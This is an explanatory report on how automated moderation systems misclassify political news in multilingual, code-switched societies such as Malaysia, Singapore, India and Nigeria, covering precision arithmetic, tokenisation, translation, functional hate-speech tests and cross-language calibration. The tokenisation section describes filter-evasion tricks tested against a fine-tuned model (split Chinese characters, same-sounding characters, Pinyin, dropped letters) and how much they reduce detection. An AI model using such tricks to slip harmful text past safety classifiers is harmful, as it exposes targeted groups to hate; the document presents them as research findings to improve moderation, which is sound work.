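# How automated moderation errs on political news in multilingual, code-switched societies

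## What a moderation system does with a news post

Content moderation means checking social media posts against the platform's rules and the law, and acting on those that break them. Software does most of the checking because people could not keep up with the volume. Users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok between April and June 2026, and the company removed about 188.3 million of them. Automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a news item on the company's quarterly enforcement figures.

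Moderation software sometimes removes posts that break no rules and leaves up posts that do. Political news is prone to both errors because a report about a racial threat uses many of the same words as the threat. Code-switching, or code-mixing, which means using two or more languages in one conversation, sentence or even word, makes moderation harder still. People do it all day in Malaysia and Singapore and, on a far larger scale, in India and Nigeria. A system that handles plain English well may handle code-switched posts badly.

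### The languages and the politics

Malay is Malaysia's national language. Large minorities speak Chinese languages (Mandarin, Cantonese, Hokkien and others) or Tamil, and English is common in business and the urban press. Malaysians call the everyday blend of these languages *bahasa rojak*, after a fruit and vegetable salad. Singapore's official languages are English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. English dominates in schools and government, while Singlish, the colloquial variety, takes words and grammar from the other three and from Hokkien.

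India's constitution lists 22 languages, and hundreds of millions of people mix one or more of them with English. The mix of Hindi and English is called Hinglish, and the mix of Tamil and English is called Tanglish. Much of this text is romanised, meaning that people type a language in Latin letters although it has its own script. Nigeria has more than 500 languages. Hausa is the main one in the north, Yoruba in the south-west and Igbo in the south-east. English is the official language, and Nigerian Pidgin, which grew out of English, is a common language for speakers of all the others.

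Political reporters in these countries cannot avoid naming race and religion, because political institutions use these categories. Several Malaysian parties organise by ethnicity or faith, and the constitution protects the "special position" of the Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, so a story about university places is also about race. Singapore elects most of its members of parliament in teams that must each include a minority candidate. India reserves parliamentary seats for historically excluded castes and tribes. Nigerian parties habitually consider whether a presidential candidate comes from the north or the south, which often means whether the candidate is Muslim or Christian.

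Political news also often mentions banned groups. Nigeria's government has outlawed both the jihadist group Boko Haram and a separatist movement, the Indigenous People of Biafra, and a court report on either has to name it. Platforms also keep their own lists. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes posts that support groups on its list under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals.

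### One post, from upload to appeal

In an invented but ordinary case, a Malaysian news portal posts a story with the English headline "Four charged over call to attack temple", a photo of police outside a court, and the caption "Polis kata kumpulan tu ajak orang serang kuil, so please jangan share video lama. 大家冷静." In English, this means "Police say the group urged people to attack a temple, so please don't share the old video. Everyone stay calm." The caption starts in Malay, mixes in English and ends in Chinese. It breaks no rule, but it contains the Malay words for "attack a temple".

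The post can enter the moderation system when software scans it at or soon after upload, or when somebody reports it, such as a reader, a political opponent or a government office. The scanning software first splits the post into parts that a model can process. The caption is already text. Software extracts any lettering from the photo, such as a slogan on a banner, and a separate check may compare the photo with images that the platform has already banned.

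The post then goes to a classifier, a model that gives it a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break a particular rule. Large platforms run many classifiers, so the temple story may get one score for incitement to violence, another for hateful conduct and another for support of a banned group. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 break the rule. A classifier can be well calibrated in one language but not in another.

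The system acts on a post when its score passes a threshold set by the platform. Many systems have two thresholds. Platforms seldom publish theirs, but suppose, for illustration, that one removes posts above 0.95 automatically, sends those between 0.60 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and allows the rest. If the temple story scores 0.40, it stays up. If it scores 0.75, it waits for a reviewer, who may read Malay but not Chinese and may not reach it until the news is stale. If it scores 0.97, the system removes it without human review. Platforms can also limit a post's reach without removing it. TikTok, for example, can make a post ineligible for recommendation, which leaves it on the account but cuts off most of the audience.

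Removal often brings a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards restricting or closing the account. A newsroom that posts dozens of stories a day about the same trial can collect strikes quickly if the classifier keeps making the same mistake.

The portal can appeal. TikTok says it notifies people when it removes their content or accounts, gives the reason and lets them contest the decision. At Meta, people usually handle appeals, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of Financial Times reporting. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but makes no equivalent promise about a single removed post.

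### Counting the errors

Acting against a post that breaks no rule is over-removal, or a false positive. Leaving up a post that does break one is under-removal, or a false negative. Four measures describe how often these happen, and people confuse them constantly:

- The false-positive rate is the share of rule-abiding posts that the system wrongly acts on.
- Precision is the share of the posts acted on that really broke a rule.
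- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches.
- Prevalence is the share of all posts that break a rule. It describes the platform's content, whatever the software does.

The confusion matters because a classifier can have a low false-positive rate and still have very low precision. Suppose a classifier screens a million posts with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The two columns differ only in how common violations are.

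| Illustrative figures, per million posts | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct removals | 8,000 | 800 |
| Violations missed | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrong removals | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Precision | about 45% | about 7% |

The software is identical in both columns. At the lower prevalence there are ten times fewer violations to find, while the pool of innocent posts hardly changes, so the wrong removals hardly change either. In symbols, with recall R, false-positive rate F and prevalence p:

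precision = (R × p) ÷ (R × p + F × (1 − p))

Precision is one half when the prevalence p equals F ÷ (R + F), about 1.2% here. Below that, most removals are mistakes. A prevalence of 0.1% is a plausible guess for professional news, since editors and lawyers have usually checked a story before publication.

Raising the threshold reduces wrong removals but misses more violations. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05% and recall to 50%. At 0.1% prevalence, the system now makes 500 correct removals and about 500 wrong ones per million posts, which raises precision from 7% to about 50%. But it misses 500 violations instead of 200, and the stricter setting is harder to justify if some of those are calls to burn a temple. The alternative is to send every doubtful post to a human reviewer. At the original setting the system flags 10,790 posts per million, which would take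 about 180 hours to read at a minute each.

The example's prevalence of about 0.1% is realistic for a single rule. In the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* put the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% and of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%, though Meta counts views of violating posts, while the example counts the posts themselves. The example's 1% false-positive rate is well above Meta's average. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, and about one removal in ten was an error.

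At 1% prevalence, the formula gives a precision of 89%, close to the 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram that Meta reported for mid-2026. At 0.1% prevalence, the same system would be right in only 44% of its removals. A platform could therefore truthfully publish a precision above 90% and still be wrong more often than right when it removes professional news. Nobody outside the companies can check whether that happens, because none of these figures separates out news. The false-positive rate for news may also be higher than average, because political reports have to repeat much of the forbidden vocabulary.

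Meta measures precision by relabelling a sample of the posts it has acted on, according to its *Precision* (2025). The sample spans several languages, and the company is confident that it represents the world. A global average can still hide a high error rate in one language or mix of languages. If 2% of removals were in mixed Malay and half of those were wrong, a precision of 92% on the rest would give 91% overall. Error rates also change over time. A bug briefly more than doubled the number of Meta's false positives in late 2025, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

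Recall figures are harder to obtain, because finding out what a system missed means sampling the posts it left alone. The European Union's Digital Services Act now obliges platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and the first reports in a common format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects what the eight largest social platforms declared for the second half of 2025. Five of those platforms are most relevant here.

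| Platform's own figures, EU, second half of 2025 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

As the table shows, accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor measure of how well a system catches violations when they are rare. Software that removed nothing would be 99.9% accurate if 0.1% of posts were violations. Facebook reports accuracy that rounds to 100% but misses nearly half the violations. YouTube's systems are 98.9% accurate but, by the company's own figures, catch almost no violations.

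The rows can't be compared with one another either. If TikTok's three figures come from one sample, about 96% of the posts in that sample must have broken a rule, which cannot be true of TikTok as a whole. YouTube's figures fit a sample in which about 1% did. TikTok's precision therefore applies to a test set very unlike the ordinary videos on the platform. Its appeals data loosely support this. TikTok restored around 6.3 million videos after successful appeals in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.3% of all it removed, allAfrica reported. That is more than the 2.4% of wrong removals that its EU precision implies, even though not everyone with a wrongly removed video appeals. The two figures cover different places and periods, though.

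EU law also requires these measures for each of the Union's 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Even complete reports would leave out Malay, Tamil, Chinese, Hindi and Hausa, which are not official EU languages. Facebook's precision is 96% in Europe and 91% worldwide, which is consistent with the software doing worse in languages outside Europe. But the two figures come from different periods and methods, so the gap alone doesn't prove this.

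### The move to AI-first enforcement in 2026

Until recently, platforms usually relied on narrow classifiers for most posts and sent the doubtful ones to a large workforce, much of it employed by contractors. The balance is now shifting fast toward automation. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that platforms should treat the automation they adopted during the pandemic as temporary. Its *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (July 2026) calls automation a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech.

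Meta has gone furthest in public, announcing in March 2026 that it would move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new systems consistently beat the existing ones in its tests. The new systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and Meta says they handle context and slang better. The same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon rely less on outside moderation firms.

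By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta aimed to raise that share to nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources put the savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and pointed to tests in which its models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. One insider countered that the models still remove or quietly hide harmless posts, and that oversight was too thin for such a rapid rollout.

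Both can be right, because an average gain of 13% is compatible with losses in particular languages, and Meta gave no breakdown by language. The Decoder reports that Meta trains the models on past decisions by its human reviewers. If those reviewers tended to misjudge mixed Malay or Pidgin posts from Malaysia or Nigeria, the new system could learn the same errors, and fewer people would be left to notice them.

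Trujillo and colleagues found that about 91% of the decisions TikTok filed in the EU's public database for late 2025 were fully automated. In August 2025 the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). It cut more trust and safety staff in Singapore in July 2026, and layoffs were also reported in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The company described the July layoffs as a reorganisation around key hubs and did not attribute them to AI. It did not tell the newspaper how many people in Singapore lost their jobs, and it is unknown whether any of them reviewed Malay, Tamil or Chinese posts.

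Much less is certain about X and YouTube. X reported using no automation in nearly all the decisions it filed in the EU database, although it made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call that implausible. YouTube reported far more automation in its own transparency report than in the database.

Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. If that holds, the systems can process posts in many smaller Indian and Nigerian languages for the first time, which should help catch incitement that used to go unread. But coverage only describes which languages the system accepts as input. Meta published no accuracy figures by language and did not mention text that mixes languages. Its March announcement gives an error reduction for only one policy area, adult sexual solicitation, where it reports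 a drop of more than 60%. A caption about a temple and a court case is unlikely to trigger that rule.

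## How mixed-language text is misread

A system that accepts Malay, Tamil and Chinese may still misread a post that mixes them. Before a classifier scores a post, software often has to guess the language, split the text into pieces and perhaps translate it, and each step can lose some of the meaning. Even when all the steps work, the wording can still lead the classifier to a wrong score. The invented temple caption could run into most of these problems.

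### Guessing the language

Many systems start with a language detector, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be Malay, English, Chinese and so on. The system can then use the top guess to choose a classifier, a word list or a human reviewer. The temple caption mixes three languages, so whichever one the detector picks, the caption goes to a model that is weak in the other two. If the detector picks English, an English-only model can use little beyond "so please", "share" and "video". It would probably pass both the harmless report and a real call to attack a temple written in the same mixture.

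For *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) collected insults, threats and other attacks from Reddit forums popular with Singaporeans. They ran a language detector on almost 17 million comments to find those in Malay, Indonesian and Singlish. The detector often labelled a mixed comment, with high confidence, as a single language, usually English, so they kept only comments that it rated most likely Indonesian and next most likely Malay, or the reverse. Of the 15,000 comments that annotators then labelled, 81.4% were in Indonesian, 10.9% in Malay and only 1.5% in Singlish. A classifier trained on this collection will have very few examples of the mixed text that people in Singapore write.

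Malay and Indonesian are so similar that a language detector can confuse them, but some words are harmless in one and abusive in the other. *Butuh* means "need" in Indonesian and is a vulgar word for the penis in Malay. *Gampang* means "easy" in Indonesian and "bastard" in Malay. If an Indonesian charity writes "kami butuh bantuan" ("we need help"), a Malay model may classify it as obscene.

In the Singapore corpus, a model trained on Indonesian tweets misread a comment written in English with some Malay. The commenter recalled being effeminate in *sekolah rendah* (primary school) and having other people use a Malay slur for him. The Indonesian model marked this as an attack, while a multilingual model got it right. On the 19 English–Malay comments in the test set, the multilingual model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 84.2 and the Indonesian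 one 72.5, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

Software can also label the language of each word separately. *Ceasing hate with MoH* (2021) does this for Hindi–English posts such as "What's your bahana?" (*bahana* means "excuse"), and converts the romanised Hindi words before classifying the post. Large language models can process mixed-language text directly, so a platform that uses them can skip routing posts by language. It may still need language detection to find a reviewer who can read the post.

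### Breaking words into pieces

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed list, which its makers compile from large amounts of sample text. The tokeniser usually keeps common English words whole but splits words that are rare in the sample into fragments, and the model has to work out their meaning from those fragments.

Malay prefixes can change the start of a word, as when *serang* ("attack") becomes the active verb *menyerang*. A tokeniser might split this into *meny* and *erang*, which is also the root of the Malay word for "groan". Romanised Tamil has no fixed spelling, so தாக்குதல் ("attack") may appear as *thaakkuthal*, *thakkuthal* or *takkudal*, and each version can split differently. A model may recognise the word easily in Tamil script but hardly at all in Latin letters. These splits are only illustrations, since every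 tokeniser has its own list of fragments. A large model trained on plenty of romanised Tamil can learn which fragments belong together.

Some people break words on purpose to get past filters. Chinese writers may split a character into its components, so that 狗 ("dog", a common insult) becomes 犭句. They may also swap in a character that sounds the same, or type in Pinyin, the Latin spelling of Mandarin. Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *SGHateCheck*, tried these tricks on Mistral 7B, an open model they had fine-tuned (trained further) to detect hate speech. It caught 93% of the hateful Mandarin sentences overall, but 80% of those in Pinyin, 70% of those with split characters and 68% of those with same-sounding ones. Missing letters, whether deliberate or careless, lowered the share of hateful Singlish sentences it caught from 80% to 63%.

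### Translating first

Some systems translate a post into English and then run an English classifier, because English has the most training data. Translation distorts figures of speech most. "Menteri kena bantai di Parlimen" is colloquial Malay for "The minister got a roasting in Parliament", but *bantai* can also mean "beat" or "slaughter", so a literal translation could turn the post into a report of a killing. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), a study of how models represent Hindi–English text, left humour and sarcasm out of its tests because earlier work had found that translation often loses their meaning.

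Haber and colleagues translated all their Reddit comments into English with Google Translate, trained an English model on the result, and compared it with five models trained on the original text. The test set had 3,000 comments, 945 of them attacks. The English model caught 49.6% of the attacks, while the best models on the original text caught 68.2%, or about 175 more. Precision was nearly the same, at 73.1% after translation and 73.8% for the best Indonesian model. Translation seems to have hidden attacks without causing many false alarms. Some of the gap may come from the English model, which differs from the others in design and training. Translation software has also improved since 2023.

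### Words without their context

A word list is the simplest filter and the easiest to fool. With help from native speakers, Haber and colleagues compiled 229 terms that often appear in attacks, including *bondol* (Malay for "loony"), *chao* (Singlish for "smelly") and *makan tai* (Indonesian for "eat shit"). They used the list sensibly, to find comments for people to judge. As an automatic filter, it would often flag harmless text, since *chao* is also a Chinese surname and how the Vietnamese word for "hello", *chào*, looks when typed without its accent. Keywords or models meant to find attacks had selected 14,000 of the 15,000 comments in the collection, yet annotators judged 58.8% of the collection harmless.

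Place names can also be mistaken for slurs. Melaka has a historic Kampung Kling Mosque, and *kling* or *keling* is now a slur for Indians in Malay. A blocklist containing the slur would flag a story about repairs to the mosque's roof.

Slang can make friendly posts look violent. In Singlish, "die die must vote" means you must vote whatever happens. A Tamil fan might write "Thalaivar speech marana mass", which means "The leader's speech was fantastic", although *marana* comes from the word for death. Chinese speakers write 笑死, "laugh to death", where an English speaker would write "LOL". Threats can also look harmless. A Malaysian can threaten a minority by writing only "13 May", the date in 1969 when race riots broke out in Kuala Lumpur.

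Sarcasm is harder still. Suppose somebody comments "Bagus lah, bakar lagi" ("Great, go on, burn some more") under a report of an arson attack on a temple. It could be a bitter complaint about the police or real encouragement. A person would check the earlier comments and who wrote it, but a classifier that receives only the comment cannot. Researchers sometimes also delete clues in the text. Azmi, Mamat and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Speech Detection of Manglish (Malay + English) in X (Twitter)*, removed emojis and hashtags, which often mark a joke, before training their models. They sensibly kept *tak* and *tidak*, both meaning "not", which text-cleaning tools often drop along with other very common words.

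The mixture of languages can itself also mislead a model. Bontempo (2026), in *EnTaCs*, labelled the language of each word in 35,650 romanised Tamil–English YouTube comments. English made up 34.3% of the words in positive comments and 24.8% in negative ones. A classifier trained on comments like these could learn to associate Tamil with hostility. It would then give a report written mostly in Tamil a higher hostility score than the same report with more English. Bontempo did not test any classifier for this effect, so it is only a plausible risk.

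### Text inside pictures

Software can also misread the lettering in a news photo. A Malaysian street scene may contain Latin letters, Chinese characters, Tamil script and Jawi, the Arabic-based script for Malay. If a marcher's placard has "JANGAN" ("don't") in small letters above "SERANG KUIL" ("attack temples"), software that misses the top line would find a call to violence in a photo of a peace march. Older Chinese signs may run from right to left. Software that reads them from left to right would turn 議會 ("parliament") into 會議 ("meeting").

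The tests described below use text alone, so they give no estimate of how often this happens.

### What the functional tests found

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random sample of labelled posts, which gives an overall score but doesn't show why errors occur. A functional test uses short sentences that each check one ability, such as telling a quoted slur from a used one. SGHateCheck covers Malay, Mandarin, Singlish and Tamil and builds on an earlier English suite, HateCheck. It uses sentence templates with a gap for the name of a group, such as the Singlish "I really cannot tahan [group] like you" (*tahan* is Malay for "bear"). ChatGPT and Google Translate drafted many of the templates, and at least two bilingual translators per language corrected or rewrote them. The Mandarin templates came from an existing multilingual suite. Filling the gaps produced 21,152 sentences. Native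 speakers checked 10,926 of these, with three people per sentence (two for Tamil), and SGHateCheck kept 10,394.

The study then fine-tuned five open models on English, Mandarin and Malay hate speech. On average, the models caught 63.6% of hateful sentences in Mandarin, 50.2% in Malay, 45.5% in Singlish and 5.8% in Tamil, which was not in the fine-tuning data. They correctly passed 96.5% of harmless Tamil sentences, but only because they passed nearly everything in Tamil.

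*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Its 31,172 sentences came from 655 templates per language, again with machine drafts and human translators. Three native speakers checked each of 16,415 sentences, and the final set kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and saw no problem with the wording. The study also ran newer models on the four earlier languages. The twelve models were nine small open ones, OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek chat model. Each received a definition of hate speech and instructions to give a one-word verdict.

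Without extra training, o3-mini did best in all eight languages, with F1 scores from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. Its scores for Malay, Mandarin, Singlish and Tamil were between 83 and 86, so Tamil was no longer far behind. The small models' scores varied much more between languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 73.9 in Singlish and 59.4 in Tamil.

The results for individual functions matter more for news. The table gives the share of sentences that o3-mini classified correctly. The examples are the English originals of the templates, and only the direct threats are hateful.

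| Function | Malay | Mandarin | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | 97% | 96% | 99% | 88% |
| Negated hate: "Let's not stand by while [group] are getting murdered" | 95% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Neutral mention: "This is the first time a [group] is nominated" | 94% | 75% | 65% | 98% |
| Denunciation that quotes hate: "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 17% | 39% | 12% | 22% |
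| Denunciation that refers to hate: "Saying that you hate [group] shows how misguided you are" | 30% | 22% | 17% | 39% |

o3-mini caught nearly all the direct threats, but it also flagged most of the statements objecting to hate. It labelled 88% of the quoted denunciations in Singlish as hateful, while Gemini labelled 99% in Singlish and 97% in Malay. Neutral mentions were easier, yet o3-mini still flagged about a third of the Singlish ones, and the neutral template about a nomination could almost be a headline. The Mandarin figure for neutral mentions is unreliable because all twelve models' scores on that test are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that only about a dozen sentences passed the quality checks.

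Accuracy on negation varies much more between models. o3-mini got 87% of the negated Tamil sentences right, Gemini 38% and Llama 3.1 8B 3%. Misreading a negation can reverse the meaning of a post, since "jangan serang kuil" ("don't attack temples") becomes a call to violence without its first word.

A model can do well on quotations by being lenient. DeepSeek's model correctly allowed 58% of the Tamil denunciations that quoted hate speech, far more than o3-mini, but it missed 45% of the openly hateful Tamil sentences. In the 2024 tests, the fine-tuned SEA-LION, a model built for South-East Asian languages, allowed 98% of such denunciations in Singlish but caught about 2% of the hate speech. These models do not seem to take quotation marks into account at all.

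Extra training on hate speech had mixed results. The score of Google's open Gemma model rose from 74.5 to 86.2 in Singlish but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. The open models often got better at handling denunciations of hate speech, but many still scored below chance. Ng and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained plenty of open hate but few examples of people arguing against it. The "Singlish" training data also came from general English-language collections of posts on Twitter and Gab, a social network, so it can't have taught the models much about Singlish.

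### How much of this is a language problem

The models' failures on quotation more likely come from treating hateful words as proof of hateful intent than from weak language skills, so better Malay or Tamil data alone would not fix them. If weak language skills were the cause, Tamil should suffer most and Singlish, the closest to English, should suffer least. But o3-mini's results are worse for Singlish than for any of the other three languages. The failure also appears in every language tested, even in models that have no trouble recognising a threat in the same language.

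Local content seems to matter for neutral mentions. SGHateCheck compares its Singlish sentences with the original English HateCheck, using the same fine-tuned models. The overall F1 scores are close, at 0.51 for Singlish and 0.54 for English, but on neutral mentions Singlish scores 0.60 and English 0.80. The Mandarin sentences adapted for Singapore score 0.49 on neutral mentions, against 0.69 for the Mandarin suite they came from. Since both suites are in Mandarin, the drop must come from the choice of groups or the translators' local revisions. For a newsroom in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore, a model tested on American or mainland Chinese examples may therefore wrongly flag ordinary sentences about Malays or Indians more often than its test results suggest.

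SEAHateCheck and SGHateCheck do not measure the effect of mixing languages. SEAHateCheck's translators preferred sentences mostly in one language, and the paper leaves code-mixed tests for later. SGHateCheck acknowledges that testing one language at a time makes its suite less realistic for Singapore. To isolate the effect, researchers have to compare posts that have the same meaning but a different mixture of languages, as the paired study *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) does with code-mixed text.

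Tests on real mixed posts exist, but they are small or flawed. Azmi and colleagues collected 9,241 tweets in mixed Malay and English, which they call Manglish. (Renjit and Idicula (2020), in *CUSATNLP@HASOC-Dravidian-CodeMix-FIRE2020*, use the same name for English mixed with Malayalam, a language of southern India.) Five bilingual annotators marked 1,210 of the tweets as hate speech. Two fine-tuned models reached accuracies of 86% and 87%, no better than labeling every tweet harmless. Their F1 scores for hate speech alone were poor, at 0.40 and 0.42.

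The study also reports scores of about 0.94 with data balanced by copying hate tweets at random. The reported running time and speed imply a test set of about 3,213 tweets, which is a fifth of the enlarged collection; a fifth of the original would be about 1,848. Copies of the same tweet therefore probably ended up in both the training and the test data. This probably makes the scores unreliable, because the models could score well by recognising tweets they had already seen.

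### Newer models and real news

Large language models have closed much of the gap on open hate. The fine-tuned models of 2024 caught 6% of the hateful Tamil sentences, while o3-mini, released in January 2025, caught 88% of the direct threats in Tamil with no extra training. Ng and colleagues call hate detection in such short texts trivial for recent models. Their results support this for threats and insults, but not for texts that quote hate to condemn it.

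The tests included no model newer than January 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Better reasoning should help with quotation and negation, which depend on how the parts of a sentence fit together. The instructions may also have made the task harder than necessary, because they included no rule allowing people to quote hate in order to condemn it. A platform can easily add that rule. But a platform that screens billions of posts has a strong reason to use small, cheap models for most of the work, and the small models tested did badly. Llama 3.1 8B got none of the quoted denunciations in Tamil right.

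How well these sentences predict errors on news is uncertain. They average about ten words and have no headline, photo or publisher's name. Real news should be easier in some ways, because a long article gives a model more evidence than a single line. Reporters normally say who made the threat and that the police are investigating, and a system could also consider whether the account belongs to a newspaper.

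News is harder to classify than the test examples in other ways. A headline or caption may be shared without its article, and a reporter may quote a whole threat, whereas the quote in the test is three words long. In most of the test's denunciations, the speaker openly calls the hate wrong, but a reporter usually repeats it without comment. "Polis kata" ("police say") is a weaker signal than "deeply hurtful" that the writer doesn't endorse the quoted words, so a model that misses the stronger signal may well miss the weaker one.

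Scores fall when sentences are more colloquial. Ng and colleagues had a language model write 12,561 sentences in a more colloquial style for the four Singapore languages. On these, o3-mini's F1 fell from 85.9 to 78.1 in Malay, from 83.1 to 79.4 in Singlish and from 86.0 to 80.0 in Tamil. Bad test sentences may explain some of the drop, since native speakers rejected 32 of the 100 Malay sentences they checked.

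Standard test scores can also hide these errors. The fine-tuned Mistral in SGHateCheck was 80% accurate on a standard collection of Chinese social media posts, yet it labelled as hateful every Mandarin test post that quoted hate speech to denounce it. Such posts are presumably too rare in the standard collection to have much effect on the score, but court reporters write them every day.

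## Why the same score means different things in different languages

Functional tests count a classifier's right and wrong verdicts, but platforms act on the score behind each verdict. A classifier can rank Tamil posts sensibly by severity and still score them all higher or lower than it would score the same posts in English. A platform that uses one threshold for both languages then treats their speakers differently.

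### Calibration and how to measure it

The well-calibrated classifier described earlier, whose scores of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, satisfies one equation at every score s:

P(violation | score = s) = s

The left side is the probability that a post with score s breaks the rule. Suppose the same classifier scores 1,000 posts in each of two languages and, for simplicity, gives only three different scores. The platform removes every post that scores 0.8 or more.

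| Score | Posts in each language | Violations in language A | Violations in language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 50 |

If a score of 0.80 is right 80% of the time in language A but only 50% of the time in language B, a platform that removes 100 posts with that score in each language will wrongly remove about 20 in A and 50 in B. The scores are the same in both languages, so the platform can't detect the difference unless someone labels the posts.

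The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the posts into bands by score, take the gap in each band between the average score and the observed share of violations, and average the gaps. Bands with more posts get more weight:

ECE = Σ (posts in band ÷ all posts) × |observed share − average score|

Language A has an ECE of 0. Language B has 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.05, or 5%, even though half of its removals are wrong. The ECE is small because most posts are harmless and score low, and they count for more in the average than the few that the platform acts on. If only one post in a hundred scored 0.80, the error in that band would add just 0.3 percentage points to the ECE.

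Researchers who test guardrail models often use a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that measures confidence in whichever verdict the model gives, so a score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence that the text is safe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models this way in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on users' messages to chatbots and 11.4% on the chatbots' replies, and several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Newer models do better, and the best in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) has an average ECE of 8.75%. But Qwen3Guard has much less reliable confidence, even though it is one of the strongest classifiers in that comparison. Developers also use the word "calibrated" loosely. *IndicGuard* (2026) calls a threshold calibrated because the model's F1 scores for users'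 messages and chatbots' replies are nearly equal, which doesn't test calibration.

### How scores shift between languages

Google's Perspective API scores how toxic a comment is. In late 2023, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues ran it on German tweets about Covid vaccines and on English translations of the same tweets (*Toxic Bias*, 2023). The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. A moderation system using these scores would on average have acted on four times more tweets in German than in translation. Machine translation can soften an insult, which might explain part of the gap, but Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation. A handful of exact values also made up more than 10% of the German scores, which suggests a fault inside the model. German has far more training data than Malay or Tamil, so even a well-resourced language can have this problem.

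The direction of the shift depends on the system. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), guardrail models can learn to give text a higher score for unsafe content just because it is in a non-Latin script. Such a model would remove too many posts in Tamil script or Chinese characters and might allow the same words in Latin letters. Models can also overrate the severity of slang. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), language models gave 100 derogatory Bangla terms an average severity of 3.88 out of 5, while native speakers gave them 2.99.

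Other models are too lenient outside English. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested eight models that grade chatbot answers, where a higher score means a better or safer answer. Each model scored the same answers in 23 languages. Scores tended to be high in Hindi and Hebrew and low in English, French and Italian. With the same cutoff for every language, one model accepted 23% of the English answers in a safety test and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. If a platform filtered text this way, harmful posts in languages with less training data would get through more often. The usual quality check, whether a model prefers the better of two answers, did not reveal the problem because the models did well on it in nearly every language.

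In the broadest recent measurement, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 of the best open decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. Each model answered matching questions in 14 languages, including Malay, Chinese, Hindi and Tamil, on tasks ranging from sorting news by topic to spotting toxic text. For each model, the researchers found the probability threshold above which 95% of its English answers were right, then applied that threshold unchanged to the other languages.

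| | Change in accuracy from English, in points | Change in confidence from English, in points | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 95% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

On average across the 13 other languages, the models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy, so they were more overconfident outside English. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%, even though the models accepted fewer answers. The models did nearly as well in Malay as in English. On the safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average and confidence by 1.3.

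The choice of model matters a great deal for Tamil. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. In Malay, models from every family lost about 2 points or less. A platform that tested Qwen3.8 only on English and Malay would not find out how badly it does in Tamil.

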